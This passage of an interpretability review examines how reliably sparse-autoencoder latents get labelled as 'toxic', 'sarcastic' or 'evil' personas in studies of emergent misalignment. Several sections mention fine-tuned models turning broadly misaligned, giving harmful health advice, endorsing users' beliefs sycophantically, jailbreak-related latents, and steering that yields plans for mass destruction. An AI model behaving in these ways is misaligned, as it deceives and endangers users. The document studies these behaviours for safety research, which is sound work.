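The detection column is the most informative, because detection looks reliable when only the labeler changes (0.747 and 0.846) and very unreliable when the passages change (0.178 and 0.071). The change of passages probably explains the gap. A difference in how much the latents vary can't explain it, because the standard deviation of detection scores is roughly 0.05 to 0.06 in both experiments. Two labelers who read the same ten passages write labels that score about equally well, but when one labeler reads a different ten from the same latent, the old score hardly predicts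 the new one. The high figures are therefore good evidence that labelers agree about a set of passages, but much weaker evidence that they agree about a latent.

Asking a second model to label the same passages can only partly confirm a persona label. If another model read the passages that OpenAI's o3 read for latent #10 and also described toxic speech, that would rule out a quirk of o3, but the label could still result from a quirk of the passages.

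Fuzzing scores are unreliable even in the easiest test, which rewords a label without changing its meaning. The rewording shouldn't affect whether the right tokens are marked, but the intraclass correlation (ICC) is only 0.240 for Pythia and 0.267 for Apertus. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing scores depend on surface wording, and they advise against using fuzzing alone.

The good results for simulation and detection in that row may be slightly inflated, because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia instead, the ICC was 0.797 for simulation and 0.868 for detection, so this seems to be a minor problem.

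None of these latents was chosen because it looked like a persona, and passages of 32 tokens may suit persona latents especially badly.

### Why the best-scoring latents change

On each model, the top ten latents by detection score from two draws had on average less than one latent in common, which is close to what picking ten at random would give. A researcher who wants ten well-explained latents would naturally take the ten with the highest scores, and would therefore get a mostly different set from each draw. The average detection score barely changed, staying between 0.611 and 0.629 for Pythia across the five draws.

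Both results follow from how coarse the score is. The scorer makes a yes-or-no decision about each of twenty passages, ten that activate the latent and ten that don't, so one changed decision moves the score by 0.05. That is nearly as large as the standard deviation between latents. Over the 239 Pythia latents in this experiment, such changes mostly cancel, so the average barely moves. This cancelling does not stabilise the top ten, because a latent often reaches the top partly by chance, and chance favours different latents when the experiment is repeated.

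The same problem appears, less severely, when the labeler changes. For Pythia, the ten best latents by detection with Gemini Flash's labels included only one of the ten best with GPT-4o-mini's labels, despite the ICC of 0.747. With reworded labels, the overlap was about nine out of ten.

Mean simulation and purity scores varied considerably across draws, although Van der Ben and colleagues describe mean scores as stable across most conditions. Pythia's mean simulation score was 0.522 on one draw and −0.124 on another. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large in an average over 239 latents if each latent had its own random passages. The five draws also rank in the same order for Apertus, whose scores ranged from 0.459 down to −0.128. Something common to all latents probably differed between draws. For example, a shared random seed may have picked passages of the same rank for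 every latent.

These shifts lower the ICC because the version that van der Ben and colleagues use for draws counts them as noise within latents. A rough correction for the shifts, based on their published means and standard deviations, raises the ICC for simulation from −0.021 to about 0.12 for Pythia and from −0.049 to about 0.04 for Apertus. These values are still poor, so the main conclusion holds, but the negative values don't show that simulation is worse than useless.

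Another reason to be careful with the simulation results is that the paper describes a prediction for every token, as in the original method, but the prompt in its appendix asks for one number per passage. If the experiment used that prompt, each score is a correlation over a small number of passages, so unstable scores are to be expected. Token-by-token simulation might do better.

The share of variance in Pythia's simulation scores attributed to the draw also differs between the paper's main text (59%) and its appendix (50%). Both figures are far larger than the 2% that the appendix attributes to the type of SAE.

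For studies that compare SAE designs, van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the scoring on several draws and distrusting the scores if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top-ranked latents overlap less than twice as much as chance predicts. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, the number of passages and how they chose them, the number of draws, the labeler's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. Neither persona study could report a measure of stability, because neither scored its labels.

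### Stable scores and stable wording

A latent's score can vary even when its label is stable. Latent 2208 in Pythia received nearly identical labels on all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Its detection score was 0.650 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues infer that the noise came from the test passages, not the labels.

A latent's label can also change subject while its simulation scores stay similar. For latent 7223, the labeler described biological pathogens on the other corpora and computer viruses on GitHub code, but the scores stayed within 0.187 of one another. A reader who saw only the scores would have no reason to suspect the change.

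Van der Ben and colleagues directly compared the wording of labels for the same latent by converting each label into a vector with a small language model and computing the cosine similarity between the vectors. The average similarities look high.

| What varied | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.840 | 0.824 |
| Labeler | 0.853 | 0.841 |
| Draw | 0.892 | 0.878 |
| Wording | 0.942 | 0.949 |

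But labels can have a similarity of 0.84 and completely different meanings. Latent 3070 got labels about products and services on the Pile, "disclosures, revelations, or directives" on Wikipedia, and comments in assembly language on GitHub, yet their average similarity was 0.831. For latent 7223, whose labels described two kinds of virus, the average was 0.864, which is higher than the average for two labelers reading the same passages. So these similarity scores can't establish that labelers agree on what a latent means.

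A much simpler and more useful measurement for persona labels would be to record whether each label mentions a character, a tone or a topic, and compute kappa on the answers. "Toxic speech" and "a toxic character speaking" would probably get very similar embedding vectors, although the persona explanation depends on the difference between the two labels.

### The choice of text

Researchers knew that labels can depend on the corpus before anyone labelled an SAE latent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that the top-activating sentences for one unit of BERT could suggest a clear concept in one dataset and a different one in another. The 2023 study that separated the observational and interventional readings of a label found that even GPT-4's most confident explanations of GPT-2 neurons had high error rates.

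A change of label between corpora isn't always an error, because a latent may respond to several things, only some of which occur in source code. Van der Ben and colleagues make this point, but they also note that the Pile and C4 are both general web text. On simulation, the top tens from those two corpora overlapped less than chance would predict, which specialisation doesn't explain very well.

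The corpus also determines which latents can be labelled. Of the 258 Pythia latents with an activating passage in at least one of the four corpora, only 190 had one in all four, and 121 had ten in each. A latent for a chatbot's behaviour under a jailbreak might have hardly any good examples in an encyclopedia.

The labels for Llama latent 87027, Arditi and Chen's "evil persona", may conflict because the labelers were given different text. Claude Sonnet 4, which was given chats, described jailbreak attempts, while the two Neuronpedia labelers, which may have been given only general text, described vocabulary. But the labelers were also different models with different prompts. Giving one labeler the chat passages and the general passages separately would show whether the text explains the conflict for this latent.

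Even within one corpus, the random choice of passages could affect whether a label mentions a character. Suppose that 30 of a latent's 100 strongest passages quote a villain and the other 70 are merely abusive. A labeler who receives ten at random will see three that quote a villain on average, but about one draw in seven will contain five or more, and about as many will contain one or none. A labeler could sensibly choose "villainous characters" after the first kind of draw and "abusive language" after the second.

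### Three labelers and three experts

Kim and colleagues compared labelers on a much larger scale. They collected three labels for each of the 16,384 latents in an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-9b, one each from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They scored every label by detection, by fuzzing, and by an embedding score, which tests whether the label's vector is closer to passages that activate the latent than to passages that don't.

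Their software, DECODE, also computes a consensus score. It splits the labels into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and averages the phrases' scores. A phrase scores 1 if all three labelers contributed to its group, 0.5 if two did, and 0 if only one did. If two labelers wrote "sarcasm" and the third wrote "online reviews", the consensus would be (0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or about 0.33.

Consensus may be low here because the labelers are different models or because they read different text. Llama read 20 passages per latent, sampled evenly from weak to strong activations, while the other two labels came from Neuronpedia and were based on different inputs. The results of van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the text could matter a lot.

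Three researchers with experience in interpretability then used DECODE to sort the latents into five categories:

- **Well-explained:** the labels capture what the activating passages have in common.
- **Missed syntax:** the labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix.
- **Missed context:** the labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone.
- **Noisy activation:** the passages have no coherent pattern to describe.
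- **Incoherent splitting:** two latents divide one concept without a clear boundary.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Missed syntax | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Missed context | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Noisy activation | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Incoherent splitting | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

These shares are less precise than they look. Each expert categorised only about a hundred latents by hand (88, 85 and 106), and a classifier extended those judgments to the other 16,000 or so. To check the results, one of the paper's authors labelled 233 latents with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with these labels using macro-F1, which averages accuracy across categories, weights rare and common ones equally, and is 1 for a perfect match. The experts' own judgments scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and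 the classifier's between 0.23 and 0.29. The classifier would probably score higher on typical latents, because the 233 include many difficult cases.

The near-even split between well-explained latents and the rest is partly a result of the design. DECODE sends latents with low average scores straight to the group that needs revision, and Kim and colleagues chose the default cutoff to roughly balance the two groups.

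Missed context is the category most relevant to the concern about personas. The label "insults", for example, would belong there if every passage was also a villain's speech. It is also one of the least certain categories, because the experts assigned it by hand to only two, three and two latents, from which the classifier produced totals of 731, 243 and 590. The category's definition mentions tone but not role, so an expert could accept "sarcastic remarks" as complete without checking whether the remarks came from a sarcastic character.

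The categories don't include the opposite mistake, in which the label adds something the passages don't support. This mistake is the more pressing concern for "toxic persona" and "sarcastic persona".

The "noisy activation" category could also include real persona latents, because a latent that reflects a long stretch of a document might look like noise in short excerpts. An expert might well put Wang and colleagues' latent #401, labelled "mixed-genre textual corpus", in this category, despite its effect on GPT-4o.

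The experts agreed moderately well, with kappa between 0.481 and 0.663 for each pair. They differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a latent well-explained or noisy. Only 33 latents had manual judgments from more than one expert, so these values probably rest on few cases. The values also measure agreement about whether existing labels are adequate, and people writing labels from scratch might agree less.

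Kim and colleagues noticed that reading order affected how experts judged the labels. One expert read the labelers' shared phrases before the passages, and later had to reverse three decisions. For latent 10361, the expert saw the phrase "missing", found few matches in the text, and rejected the labels. On a closer look, the passages did express the idea, in phrases like "citation omitted". The other two experts formed their own hypothesis first and didn't have this problem. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, but the persona studies weren't blinded, and knowing that a latent makes a model misbehave seems at least as likely to influence a reader as seeing a suggested phrase.

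### Agreement between scorers

Scorers can agree closely even when labelers don't, because a scorer only has to decide which passages fit a label. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *C²R*, a paper about a training method that makes SAE latents less redundant. They used GPT-5-mini to score labels and ran a small study to check whether people would reach the same results.

Three annotators each labelled 30 latents from Gemma-2-2B. For each latent, an annotator read passages that activated it, wrote a one-sentence label of at most 30 words, and then predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. Each annotator made 450 predictions, which matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time on average. The correlation between human and model scores was lower, averaging 0.74 and ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 between annotators.

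The annotators predicted from their own labels, while GPT-5-mini predicted from labels written by a language model, so the study changed both the labeler and the scorer. It therefore doesn't test scoring alone, although Jin and colleagues present it as a validation of GPT-5-mini as a scorer. The close match suggests that the two sets of labels were interchangeable for this task, but Jin and colleagues compared only the predictions and scores, not the wording of the labels.

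Labels can be interchangeable in a test and still differ in meaning, particularly when the test is easy. In the paper's example for the scorer, the label is about round or circular shapes. Most of the passages that don't fit it are about something unrelated, such as stock trading or a customer who changes their mind. One is harder to rule out because it mentions the eleventh "round" of a competition. The scorer would make almost the same choices on this list if the label were "round things", "circular objects" or "descriptions of shape".

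In the same paper, Jin and colleagues made a cleaner comparison of scorers by replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 and rescoring the latents for five kinds of SAE. The correlations between the two models' scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, and the averages differed by less than 0.01. So the choice between these two scorers matters little, at least for this test. However, they are closely related models from one company and could make the same errors.

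For a persona latent, the analogous test would tend to compare villainous speech with passages about cooking or football. The labels "toxic persona" and "offensive language" could both pass, and any number of scorers could agree that they do. A random sample of web text is unlikely to contain many passages in which a villain speaks politely, so someone would have to add passages that distinguish the two labels.

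## Whether a label singles out one latent

Test passages about cooking or football can show that a label fits a latent, but not how many other latents it would fit. "Toxic persona" might also describe a neighbour of latent #10 in the same SAE, a latent from a network that never learned anything about characters, or a different latent in an SAE retrained from scratch. Most of the evidence on these possibilities comes from ordinary latents.

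### Many latents, one label

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) counts how often labels repeat among 722 latents from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Marks and colleagues had labelled these latents by hand for a study of how latents combine into circuits. The 722 latents have only 235 distinct labels. 82.1% of the latents share their label with at least one other, and 101 are labelled "plural nouns".

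The information lost when latents share a label can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so identifying one of N equally likely latents takes log₂ N bits, or 9.50 bits for 722 latents. If n latents share a label, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to identify the latent. In the table, a site is one component of the language model at one layer.

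| Label | Latents | Sites | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 | 6.66 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 | 5.17 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 | 4.64 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 | 3.32 |
| any unique label | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average over all latents is

$$H(F \mid A) = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,\log_2 n_a = 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

where F is the latent, A is its label, and n_a is the number of latents with label a. A reader who knows the label is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely latents (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

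These figures probably overstate the problem for a single SAE. Each site has its own SAE, and users of a label normally know which SAE it belongs to. If the 101 "plural nouns" latents were divided evenly among 18 SAEs, each would have five or six, and the label would leave about 2.5 bits of uncertainty about which latent was meant. The ten "she" latents are clearer evidence because they all come from one site. The paper's counts also contain an unexplained discrepancy. It lists 470 Gemma latents and 277 Pythia latents, 747 in total, and mentions only one duplicate.

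The sample is also unusual, in that all fifteen of the most common labels concern singular and plural forms or the pronouns "he" and "she". A random sample of latents would probably have fewer repeated labels. But persona latents are a similarly narrow sample, because Wang and colleagues kept the latents that most strongly produce one kind of behaviour.

McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat even more often than human ones, but did not test this. Exact matches seem less likely among machine-written labels, because language models often write whole sentences, which rarely match word for word, while these human labels average about three words. Exact matching also misses labels that share a meaning. For example, McCann counts "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" as different labels.

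Ordinary scores don't show whether a label singles out one latent. McCann proves that if two latents have the same label and are active on the same test passages, their detection scores must be equal. Real latents meet this condition only approximately, but the label "plural nouns" could still score 0.95 for one latent and fit many others just as well. One of McCann's corrections divides the detection score by the number of latents that share the label, which would reduce 0.95 to about 0.009. This correction is crude because a labeler could avoid the penalty by adding an irrelevant word to each label.

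Four of the ten GPT-4o latents (#31, #55, #89 and #340) have "sarcasm" or "sarcastic" in their short name or description. If someone writes only that fine-tuning activated "a sarcasm latent", even a reader with the list of ten cannot tell which of the four is meant. The published short names distinguish the four from one another, but not necessarily from the rest of the dictionary's 2.1 million latents. If one latent in 10,000 fit the label "sarcastic advice", the label would apply to 210 of them. Wang and colleagues labelled too few latents for anyone to know the real number.

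### Splitting and absorption

The four sarcasm latents have decoder directions that are correlated but not identical, which feature splitting could produce. In feature splitting, an SAE divides a concept among several narrower latents. For example, it may have latents for algebra and geometry but none for mathematics in general. In a related failure, feature absorption, a narrow latent takes over some of a broad latent's cases. Jin and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that does not activate on "short" and "small" because those words have their own latents.

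Both failures arise because SAEs are trained to use few latents. Suppose the activation vector for "short" has a component of 3 along a direction for "starts with S" and a component of 4 along a perpendicular direction for everything else about the word. With one latent for each direction, the SAE needs activations of 3 and 4, a total of 7. A single latent pointing along the diagonal can rebuild the same vector with an activation of 5, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. A penalty on total activation therefore favours the diagonal latent, and so does TopK, because the diagonal latent uses one of the k places instead of two. The "starts with S" latent then doesn't activate on "short", even though the word starts with S.

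Jin and colleagues' remedy discourages splitting a concept across latents by adding a penalty for pairs of latents with similar decoder directions. The penalty is based on the square root of the sum of each latent's squared activations across a batch of samples. If a concept has a strength of 3 in one sample and 4 in another, the penalty is 5 when one latent covers both samples and 7 when two latents cover one each. The number of latents a concept gets therefore depends on the training penalty as well as on the language model.

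If splitting explains the sarcasm latents, GPT-4o may have one general representation of sarcasm, which the SAE divided by setting into advice, fiction and reported speech. The correlated decoder directions fit this explanation, because latents that split from a common parent tend to stay similar to it, but they would also fit a model that has several related concepts. The four sarcasm latents among the ten look like repeated confirmation of the persona explanation, but they would amount to a single finding if they are fragments of one representation.

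Absorption could make a persona label wrong. If polite villains had their own latent, the "toxic persona" latent might not activate on them. The top-activating examples wouldn't reveal this exception, because they include only passages on which the latent is active. To find it, someone would have to write passages with polite villains and check whether the latent activates.

### Networks that have learned nothing

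Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether labels can score well when the language model has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the trained models with three random versions:

- Pythia as it was before its first training step.
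- Pythia with every weight replaced by random noise of the same scale.
- The same, but with the original token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

As a further control, they ran the trained model with each token's embedding replaced by new random noise every time the token appeared. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled and scored 100 latents from each SAE.

For the largest model, fuzzing results from the random networks overlapped with those from the trained one, while the noise control was near chance. Detection gave similar results. The random networks did relatively worse among the smaller models. An earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer model also found that label scores separated trained from random quite well.

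A network with random weights can still pass on information from its input. Except in the noise control, each token has a fixed embedding, and the weights transform it the same way every time, so an SAE can find a direction for "papers" or "Christian". Heap and colleagues show with toy models that random networks can preserve sparse structure in their input and perhaps add to it, but they leave open which effect explains their results.

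Their appendix shows nine latents from the random networks, with three passages for each. Each latent is active only on a single word or word fragment. Two of the labels mention people in a role, although the networks had learned nothing about people. One latent is active on "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", and the labeler described it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. Another is active on "trainers", and its label begins with people who train others, although one of the passages is about Asics shoes.

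Much of the response to the paper focused on these single-token latents. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argues that they are the easiest latents to label, because "activates on this token" is easy for a scorer to apply. The thread also quotes Anthropic's account of its one-layer experiment, in which the random network had single-token latents but also latents that were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as code, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations of the latter that made much sense. In another reply, a commenter blames the evaluation method and bets that latents from random networks are much worse than those from real models.

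Heap and colleagues' own data support these replies. They measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here p_t is the share of the latent's total activation across its top-activating examples that falls on token t. A latent that activates only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that splits its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. The random networks mostly produced latents with low entropy, and the scores tended to fall as entropy rose. Only the trained network produced latents with both high entropy and good scores.

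Persona latents should belong to this last group. Wang and colleagues found that many of their latents are active on tokens with no obvious relation to the label. This suggests high entropy, so the single-token explanation doesn't fit them well. But high entropy isn't enough, because latents from the noise control also had it, and their labels predicted almost nothing. A persona latent would also need a good score, and neither persona study published one.

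Arditi and Chen's "evil persona", Llama latent 87027, is a good candidate for an entropy check, because one of its labels on Neuronpedia is the single word "don". If a latent in a random network were active only on "DAN", the usual abbreviation for "Do Anything Now", its top-activating examples in chat data might nearly all be jailbreaks that ask for an unrestricted character. A labeler could reasonably call it "jailbreak persona", and the label could score well. This explanation is unlikely for latent 87027, because steering Llama with it produced plans for mass destruction, and there is no particular reason to expect that from a direction that represented only a token.

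A high label score is weak evidence that a model has learned a character, since labels for latents from randomly initialised networks can score well too. But this doesn't imply that persona latents are artefacts. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and the steering results for persona latents don't depend on label scores.

### SAEs with random parts

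*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good label scores require an SAE that has learned good directions. The researchers kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random. Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-2B, which has presumably learned about many characters, so this is not a control without personas.

They trained three restricted versions of each SAE:

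- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate the latents are random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

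GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 latents from each version and used the labels to sort 100 test passages per latent. For one common SAE design, label scores averaged 0.88 for the soft-frozen version and 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. That is fair for the soft-frozen version's label scores, but it greatly overstates those of the frozen encoder, where only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

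This difference matters because the encoder determines which passages activate a latent, and the labeler reads those passages. The encoder could still learn in both versions with a restricted decoder, so their scores don't show that a latent with a random activation pattern usually gets a good label. The scores suggest that a latent can have an accurate input-side label even if its decoder direction is close to random. An accurate input-side label for a persona latent therefore can't replace steering, which uses the decoder direction.

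The frozen-encoder result is still a reason for caution, because a substantial minority of latents got labels that scored reasonably well even though their activation patterns were random. One label that Korznikov and colleagues print from their partly random SAEs, "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", is close to a description of a good character.

"Match" is also too strong a word for some of their other test results. Over three random seeds, the ordinary SAEs were significantly better at predicting a concept from a single latent in 21 of 30 comparisons, and at changing one fact without disturbing others in 20 of 30. The label scores come from a single run, so they can't be tested for significance in the same way.

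Their experiment with artificial data may be more worrying for personas. They generated vectors from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE with exactly 3,200 latents. When some directions were much rarer than others, three kinds recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and TopK recovered 43%, yet all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

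A villainous character is probably much rarer in web text than a plural noun, so an SAE may miss it or mix it with something more common. The 43% figure doesn't transfer to GPT-4o, whose TopK SAE is far larger and runs on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues also found that TopK lost its advantage on real activations, where its partly random versions again stayed competitive.

### Training the SAE again

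A label refers to a latent in one SAE, and another SAE for the same model may not contain that latent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. In an SAE with about 131,000 latents for part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs, the kind OpenAI used, depended more on the seed than the older ReLU design did.

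Arditi and Chen's repeated fine-tuning runs all used the same SAE. They show that fine-tuning moves largely the same latents each time, but they don't show that a new SAE would contain those latents.

The 30% figure does not imply that about three of the ten GPT-4o latents would reappear, because the ten had unusually large effects on behaviour, and such latents could be more or less stable than average. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a more suitable measurement, which estimates the probability that each latent in SAEs for GPT-2 will reappear by training several SAEs with different seeds and checking whether each contains a close enough match. Latents with a probability near 1 count as stable, and those near 0 as unstable. The same estimate for latent #10 would measure its stability directly, but it would take a lot of compute because it requires training several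 more SAEs with 2.1 million latents each.

If latent #10 did not reappear in a new SAE, its label could still be true. Two latents in the new SAE might together cover the same direction, and steering with both might have the same effect on GPT-4o's behavior as steering with latent #10. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. In its experiments on GPT-2, individual latents differed between SAEs with different starting weights, but measurements based on the whole SAE were nearly identical. If two latents did replace latent #10, "toxic persona" would describe one convenient way of dividing GPT-4o's activity, and it would be misleading to call latent #10 *the* toxic persona of the model.

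The text researchers choose for training an SAE also affects which "persona" latents they find and how many. Arditi and Chen compared four training mixes and found that chat data yielded more misalignment-relevant latents than pretraining data. Jailbreaks and role-play requests are more common in chats than on ordinary web pages, which may explain the difference. The additional latents may not represent additional concepts, however, because an SAE trained on more jailbreaks might split one jailbreak concept into several latents, each with its own alarming label.

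### A near-neighbour test

McCann also proposes discrimination scoring, which would detect shared labels, but did not run it. It compares a latent with its nearest neighbours, the latents active on the most similar set of passages. McCann measures overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of passages that activate both latents divided by the number that activate at least one. If one latent is active on 100 passages, another on 80, and both on 60, the similarity is 60/120, or 0.5.

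The test uses passages that activate only one of the two latents. In this example, 40 passages activate only the first latent and 20 activate only the second. A scorer receives the first latent's label and one passage from each group, and estimates how likely each passage is to activate the first latent. The score is the share of pairs in which the passage that does activate it gets the higher estimate. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, testing a latent takes 32 comparisons.

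McCann expects a label that fits both latents to score about 0.5. But the published formula gives no credit for ties, so a label would score 0 if the scorer rated both passages equally every time. Giving half a point for each tie would fix this.

A multiple-choice version would be easy to run on persona latents. A researcher would collect ten passages that the original labeler hadn't read for each of nine latents, latent #10 and its eight nearest neighbours. A scorer would then receive one label and the nine sets of passages in random order, and pick the set that the label describes. Guessing would succeed one time in nine. The researcher would then repeat the test with new passages, since both labels and scores can depend on which passages are sampled.

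Comparing a latent with neighbours that have similar activations tests whether the label identifies the text that activates the latent. Comparing it with neighbours that have similar decoder directions, using steered answers instead of passages, tests whether the label identifies the latent's effect on the model.

A scorer could match the short names of the four sarcasm latents to four sets of passages. Guessing would get one right on average. Scorers would probably struggle to recognise #55, "sarcasm in fiction", from web passages like the printed ones, and they might confuse #89, "sarcastic advice", with #340, "what not to do", since both involve the opposite of sensible advice. If no label let scorers tell two neighbours apart, the SAE might have split one concept arbitrarily, and it would make more sense to label and steer the two latents together.

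The same test could show whether the word "persona" helps scorers identify the latent. One group of scorers would receive the label "toxic persona" and another "toxic speech", with the same nine sets of passages. At least one neighbour should be a latent for abusive text in which no character speaks. If both groups picked latent #10 equally often, the word "persona" would not have helped. If the first group picked it clearly more often, that would be evidence for the word, which neither 2025 study provides.

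## Agreement between labels from text, steering and other methods

One labeler may read the text that activates a latent while another reads what the model writes when steered with that latent. If both choose "toxic persona", the label is less likely to be an accident of which passages were read. If their labels differ, someone has to choose one or combine them.

### Why activation and effect can differ

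An SAE's encoder determines when a latent is active, and its decoder determines what the latent adds to the reconstructed activations. Training links the two only through the reconstruction error, so they can represent different features.

Suppose the first entry of an activation vector measures how political a text is and the second measures how angry it is. Suppose also that nearly all the political text in the training corpus is angry, with activation vectors near (3, 4). A latent with the encoder row (5/3, 0) and the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) has an activation of 5 on such text and contributes exactly (3, 4). Its encoder ignores anger, so it would be just as active on a calm but equally political essay about drainage policy. But steering with it adds more anger than politics. A labeler who read the passages that activate the latent might reasonably write "politics", while one who read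 the steered answers might reasonably write "anger".

Later layers can increase the difference between a latent's label from text and its effect under steering. Steering adds the latent's decoder direction at one layer, and the layers after it determine how that changes the next token.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, treat a latent as a pair consisting of its activations and its decoder direction, and prove that similarity in one does not constrain similarity in the other. Two latents can have the same decoder direction but never be active on the same token, or be active on exactly the same tokens but have orthogonal decoder directions. Both can happen in SAEs that reconstruct the model's activations perfectly, so neither is a sign of failed training.

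They also define a causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when a researcher removes each latent's contribution. If the later layers behave linearly, it is a product:

$$s_{\text{causal}} = \rho \cdot \cos(Jd_1,\, Jd_2)$$

Here ρ measures how much the two latents are active together, d₁ and d₂ are their decoder directions, and J converts a change at the SAE's layer into a change in the output. If ρ is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.8, the causal similarity is 0.4. The causal similarity is 0 if the latents are never active together, even when their decoder directions are identical. Steering can't distinguish two such latents, because adding either direction to every token would produce the same text.

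The steered answers used to support persona labels are evidence about a latent's decoder direction, and only indirect evidence about what the latent does on text that activates it. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing latent #10's natural role when they subtracted its direction from misaligned models, because the latent is active in those models. But they subtracted the same amount at every token, however active the latent was.

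### The "provocative" latent

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025), by two members of the OpenAI team, describes a latent whose text and effects suggested different names. The researchers studied one model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, and another that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They sampled pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts, 35 pairs from the first model and 148 from the second. They then ranked latents by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributed to the bad answers.

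The same latent ranked first for both models. Of the latents tested, it also steered healthy models most strongly toward either fault, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing named this latent "provocative". GPT-5 described the web text that most activates it as "long-form political argumentation", covering policy, governance, ideological conflict and emotionally charged commentary. It described the steered answers as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". The logit-lens tokens include "outrage", "EVERYTHING", "screaming", "unacceptable", "utterly", "revolt" and "evil".

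The name matches the steered answers and the tokens but leaves out politics, the main subject of the text. That is sensible in a study of what causes bad answers, and the name is compatible with the text, since emotional political writing is often provocative. Still, someone who knew only the name would expect the latent to activate on insults and dares, and probably wouldn't expect long passages about civic policy.

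"Provocative" also fits praise of violence better than it fits undesirable validation, which is a form of excessive agreement. "Emphatic" or "extreme" would cover both effects, and would better suit tokens like "EVERYTHING" and "utterly". Dupre la Tour and Mossing themselves offer "over-the-top" as an alternative description.

The new study does not report how this latent relates to latent #10, "toxic persona". The latents can't be matched by number, because the new study ranks latents by attribution, and its own #10 is a latent whose top token is "pathetic". Similar-sounding steered answers don't establish that two latents are the same either, since latents with different activations can share a direction.

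The new name doesn't include the word "persona", although it would have fit the steered answers. Wang and colleagues called #10 a persona partly because steered answers sounded like a comic villain, and a model that produces violent rhetoric could equally be said to sound like an agitator. The OpenAI researchers therefore don't label every hostile voice a persona, but it is hard to see what rule would make one latent a persona and the other a tone.

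### From "explanatory content" to "assistant persona"

A second post from the same month, OpenAI's account of helpful-assistant features, does the opposite and changes a latent's label from a kind of text to a persona. The latent is called #-1 because its activation fell more than any other's when fine-tuning on bad advice made GPT-4o misaligned. Its first label was "explanatory content", based on web documents that GPT-5 described as instructional and explanatory. Its tokens include "Generally", "Suggestions", "Depends" and "normal".

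The post gives four reasons for the new name:

- **Web text.** The documents reminded the researchers of ChatGPT's default tone, an impression they acknowledge is subjective.
- **Chat tokens.** In conversations, the latent is most active on the last token of the marker that opens every assistant message. No other latent in the SAE is as active on that token. It is also slightly active on "ChatGPT" in the system prompt and on "you" in the user's message.
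- **Steering.** GPT-5 described answers steered toward the latent as "clear, neutral, practical advice" and answers steered away from it as "creative, abstract, and whimsical".
- **Assistant versus user.** The researchers had the model answer the same questions as an assistant and as a user. Latent #-1 ranked ninth among the latents that were more active in the assistant's answers.

Only the second and fourth reasons favour "assistant persona" over "explanatory content". The steered answers fit either label, and so does the web text.

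The assistant-versus-user comparison is weaker than it looks, because an assistant probably explains more than a user does, so a latent for explanations would also rank high. Eight latents ranked higher than #-1. Their labels would help show what the comparison picks out, but the post doesn't give them.

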